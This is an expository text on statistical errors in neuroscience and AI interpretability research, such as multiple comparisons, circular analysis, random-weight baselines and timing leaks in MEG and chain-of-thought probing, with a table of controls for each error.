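Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, ran such a test on a small network that played Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. Disabling neuron 0 had little effect, yet cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. The researchers then disabled many different combinations of neurons and averaged how much each neuron added to the score. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important.

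The average they used is the Shapley value, from game theory. Suppose a device works as long as part A or part B works. Removing either part alone changes nothing, so single lesions give both an importance of zero. The Shapley value is a part's average contribution over every possible order of adding the parts to an empty device. In half the orders, A comes first and makes the device work. In the other half, B has already made it work, so A adds nothing. A's value is therefore 0.5, as is B's by the same calculation.

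### The salmon in the scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. fMRI software divides the image into small blocks called voxels and tests whether the signal in each one changes while the photographs are displayed. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed at a threshold of p < 0.001, some of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. About eight should pass from noise alone. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at a much more lenient threshold.

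The correction was available in all the major software packages, but many researchers didn't use it. When Bennett and colleagues published the scan as a journal article, they reported that between 60 and 75% of the relevant 2008 papers in five journals had corrected for multiple tests. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 posters had. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about these corrections.

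**Multiple tests.** Time-resolved decoding of a language model can involve as many statistical tests as the analysis of a small brain scan. Suppose a researcher tests whether a 32-layer model's hidden states predict that an agent will fail, training a separate probe for each layer at each of 50 token positions. That makes 32 × 50 = 1,600 tests. If the hidden states contain no such information, about 80 of the probes (5%) will still be significant at the 5% level. Because neighbouring layers and tokens have similar hidden states, these false positives will tend to form patches on a map of layers and positions, and a patch in the middle layers could be mistaken for a real effect.

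The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/1,600, or about 0.00003. It keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it can hide real effects, especially when the tests overlap. Another approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. If 200 of the 1,600 probes passed without correction, up to about 80 of them, or 40%, could be false positives. Limiting the rate to 5% would bring that share down to one in 20 on average.

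**Circular analysis.** Researchers make a different mistake when they use the same data to choose a result and to measure how strong it is. Suppose all 1,600 probes predict success or failure at random on 100 test runs. Their accuracy will average 50%, but if their predictions are independent, the best probe will score about 67%. A researcher who picks that probe and reports its 67% will seem to have found a moderate signal, but the probe would score about 50% on 100 new runs.

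An analysis at the US National Institute of Mental Health, reported by Scientific American, found that almost half the neuroimaging studies in well-known journals had unintentional biases that could distort their conclusions. Circularity can also be slight. For example, the published τ-bench success rate seems to come from picking the better of two triggers in each setting.

**Reverse inference.** Even a real, correctly measured signal can lead to the wrong conclusion about what a person is thinking. Suppose a brain region becomes active in 80% of experiments that involve fear and in 40% of those that don't, and that one experiment in five involves fear. Then the probability that an experiment with activity in this region involves fear is

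(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.33

The activity only raises the probability from 20% to 33%. Inferring a mental process from an active brain region is called reverse inference, and Vilas and colleagues mention it among the lessons for AI research. Likewise, "damn" in Claude's J-space is evidence of error monitoring only to the extent that such words are rarer when Claude has made no error.

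### Networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which methods produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing. Maps of the pixels that supposedly drove an image classifier's decision can still look sensible after researchers randomise its weights. Probes can read information from random networks. Sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into simple features from a large dictionary, find apparently meaningful features in random networks. Even methods that intervene on a network, such as circuit search, can find explanations of random ones.

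To demonstrate the problem, the paper used BERT, an older language model from Google, with random weights. A probe on its hidden states could distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so a review containing "awful" still produces different hidden states from one containing "wonderful". Correcting for multiple tests can't remove this kind of result, because the information really is in the hidden states, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network computed the sentiment.

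A better comparison is with many random copies of the same network. If B is the number of random copies, then

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just low enough for a test at the 5% level. The paper repeated three standard probing experiments with 100 copies. In the experiment on the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing, but none reliably beat the random copies. In the experiment on parts of speech, only the middle layers reliably beat the random copies.

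The third experiment concerned claims that language models learn a map of the world. It used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states of a small model, Pythia-160m. Using only the vectors for the words in each name, before the first layer, the probes already explained about 45% of the variation (R² = 0.45). R² rose slightly through the trained layers, and the last ones reliably beat a baseline with randomised layers, where R² fell to 0.38 by the final layer. The model's layers therefore add some geographic information, but much of it is already in the word vectors. The baseline also used these trained vectors, so this version of the test shows where the information is, but not whether the model learned it.

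The sentiment result also doesn't rule out that BERT represents sentiment. The later layers did seem to perform better, and the probes used only 1,000 sentences. Single words often reveal the sentiment of a review, so a task that depends on how words combine, as in "not bad at all", would be more likely to show an advantage for a trained network.

The paper wants researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they are willing to consider, and how they will measure errors:

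error of an explanation = average, over all the questions, of the difference between its answer and the network's

Researchers would then report how much error remains, how much the explanation changes with new data or a different random seed, and which alternatives they have ruled out. These alternatives include a network with random weights, a partly trained network, and a network in which only one block of layers is random.

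Sometimes several explanations have equally small errors. For the device that works through A or B, "only A matters" and "only B matters" both predict its normal output perfectly. But if a researcher forces A on when the device should be off, the device switches on, and "only B matters" fails to predict that. We know to try that intervention in this example, but in a large network nobody knows which one to try. *The Dead Salmons* describes this ambiguity between explanations as a deeper problem than faulty statistics.

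Researchers can analyse the same circuit in a real model in many different ways. Interpretability researchers have studied for years how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) set out 18,480 defensible ways to analyse this task, which differed in details such as how to remove a component and how to score the result. The conclusions had a flip rate of 0.73 between analyses, and 0.57 for a coarser claim that ignored the circuit's size.

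Some findings do hold up when compared with random networks. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a search for readable features scored 0.80 in Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.61 in a copy with random weights. None of the 175 features in the search passed the paper's threshold of 0.75 in the random copy. The improvement from training should be measured from 0.61 rather than 0.50. The paper used only one random copy per model, which is too few for the test above.

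A control can also change what a finding means without refuting it. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to detect the effect of further training on a model's hidden states. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder's learned features with random directions, the effect was just as clear (16.4 standard deviations from the baseline, compared with 15.9 for the learned features). The change in the model was real, but the learned features weren't needed to detect it.

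### When timing gives the answer away

Successive measurements in a recording over time resemble each other, so a thousand tokens provide much less evidence than a thousand separate observations. In a simple series with a correlation of r between neighbours, n measurements estimate an average about as precisely as n × (1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. With r = 0.9, 1,000 tokens are equivalent to about 53 independent measurements. Splitting tokens at random into training and test sets also puts near-copies of the probe's training data among the test examples.

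Two unrelated quantities can be correlated just because both drift over time. An fMRI signal drifts slowly during a scan, and the salmon researchers filtered this out before their analysis. A language model's hidden states change with position in the text, and so do many of the things researchers try to decode from them, such as the model's confidence or whether it is exploring or checking. A probe trained to detect confidence may therefore mostly be detecting position in the text.

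The way researchers cut up a recording can also leak timing information into the data. Two groups found in 2026 that this had inflated the apparent success of decoding words from brain activity. An influential decoder takes three seconds of MEG from the start of each word a person hears, then processes all the words in a sentence together. Words follow each other so quickly that these windows overlap. If one word starts at 10.0 seconds and the next at 10.2, the signal they share appears 0.2 seconds earlier in the second window. A neural network can align the windows and infer that the first word lasted about 0.2 seconds. That makes "the" a much better guess than "responsibility", even if the brain activity carries no information about the word.

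In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) replaced a word decoder's MEG recordings with an artificial signal unrelated to the brain or the words. The decoder chose the right word from a set of 50 in 22.0% of cases, compared with 22.3% on real recordings. It reached 22.9% when given only the intervals between words.

In *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reported much the same for two decoders and found more leaks. The correct word was among the decoder's top ten guesses 63.2% of the time with random noise in place of brain data, and 63.7% with real data. When they filled each window with a single number, the word's duration, accuracy on the 50-word task averaged 60.9%. With the same constant in every window, it fell to 21.6%,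 close to the 20% expected from guessing.

Sentence length was another source of leakage. Some decoders number each moment of the recording, so the last number reveals how long the sentence took. Zhang and colleagues tested a decoder on new listeners who heard the same sentences as the listeners in the training data, so it could recognise a sentence by its duration. It made fewer errors on noise (0.244 per speech sound) than on brain recordings (0.362), presumably because real brain activity only interfered with the duration cue.

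MEG may still contain information about words despite these results. When Jayalath and Parker Jones made the decoder process each word separately, it could no longer use the overlap but still got 9.5% right, compared with 2% by chance. Its predictions also became more useful. Combined with a language model and five recordings of each word, they produced sentences with 36.6% of the words wrong, from a vocabulary of 92 words. This decoder is still given the time when each word begins. When Zhang and colleagues removed that information too, word identification was measurably better than noise in only one of three datasets.

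Studies of reasoning models can leak timing in the same way. Researchers often train a probe on hidden states from a fixed fraction of the way through each chain of thought, such as halfway. If the halfway point falls at token 2,000, the chain has 4,000 tokens, which nobody could know while the model was still writing. Hidden states carry some information about position, so the probe can use them to estimate the chain's final length. Long chains tend to be wrong more often, so the probe may seem to predict failure when it is only detecting length. Taking the hidden state at token 500 of every chain would avoid this particular leak.

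### Controls for a study of an AI model

Most of these errors have a fairly cheap control. Suppose again that a researcher trains probes to predict whether the web-shop agent will fail:

| Error | Control |
|---|---|
| Many tests | Shuffle the labels "success" and "failure" among runs of the same task, repeat the whole search and note the best score. Do this many times to see how often chance beats the real result. |
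| Circular analysis | Choose the layer and position on one set of tasks and report the score on another. |
| Reverse inference | Count how often the probe gives the same reading in situations where the supposed process is absent. |
| Information already in the input | Train the same kind of probe on copies of the model with random weights, and on the text alone. |
| Dependent neighbours | Keep all tokens from a task on the same side of the split between training and test data, and count runs, not tokens, when estimating uncertainty. |
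| Drift | Check how well position alone predicts failure, then compare hidden states at the same position. |
| Timing leaks | Replace the hidden states with noise, but keep the length and layout of the data. |

Researchers can detect some errors only with a control designed for the method, such as a second probe for the next word or a corrupted chain of thought with its answer line removed. Published guidance has begun to require some of these checks. For example, the checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes reporting what happens when researchers randomise the model or the data.

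All the controls in the table guard against finding something that isn't there. A method can also miss something that is there, so a negative result needs a positive control, a case where the researcher knows the method should succeed. Han and colleagues ran one by planting an artificial signal for the right answer and checking that their probe could find it.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes a method that failed such a check. The method was meant to test whether the direction that represents refusing a request lies within a three-dimensional space that represents moral content. At the token where OLMo-3-7B-Instruct is about to reply, directions already known to represent moral content scored only 0.40 to 0.47 for overlap with this space, while random directions could score as high as 0.557. The hidden states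 at that token vary along only about 15 dimensions, so even a random direction overlaps with any three of them by roughly √(3/14.7) = 0.45. A low score for refusal at that token would therefore not have been evidence that refusal is unrelated to morality, because the known moral directions scored low too.
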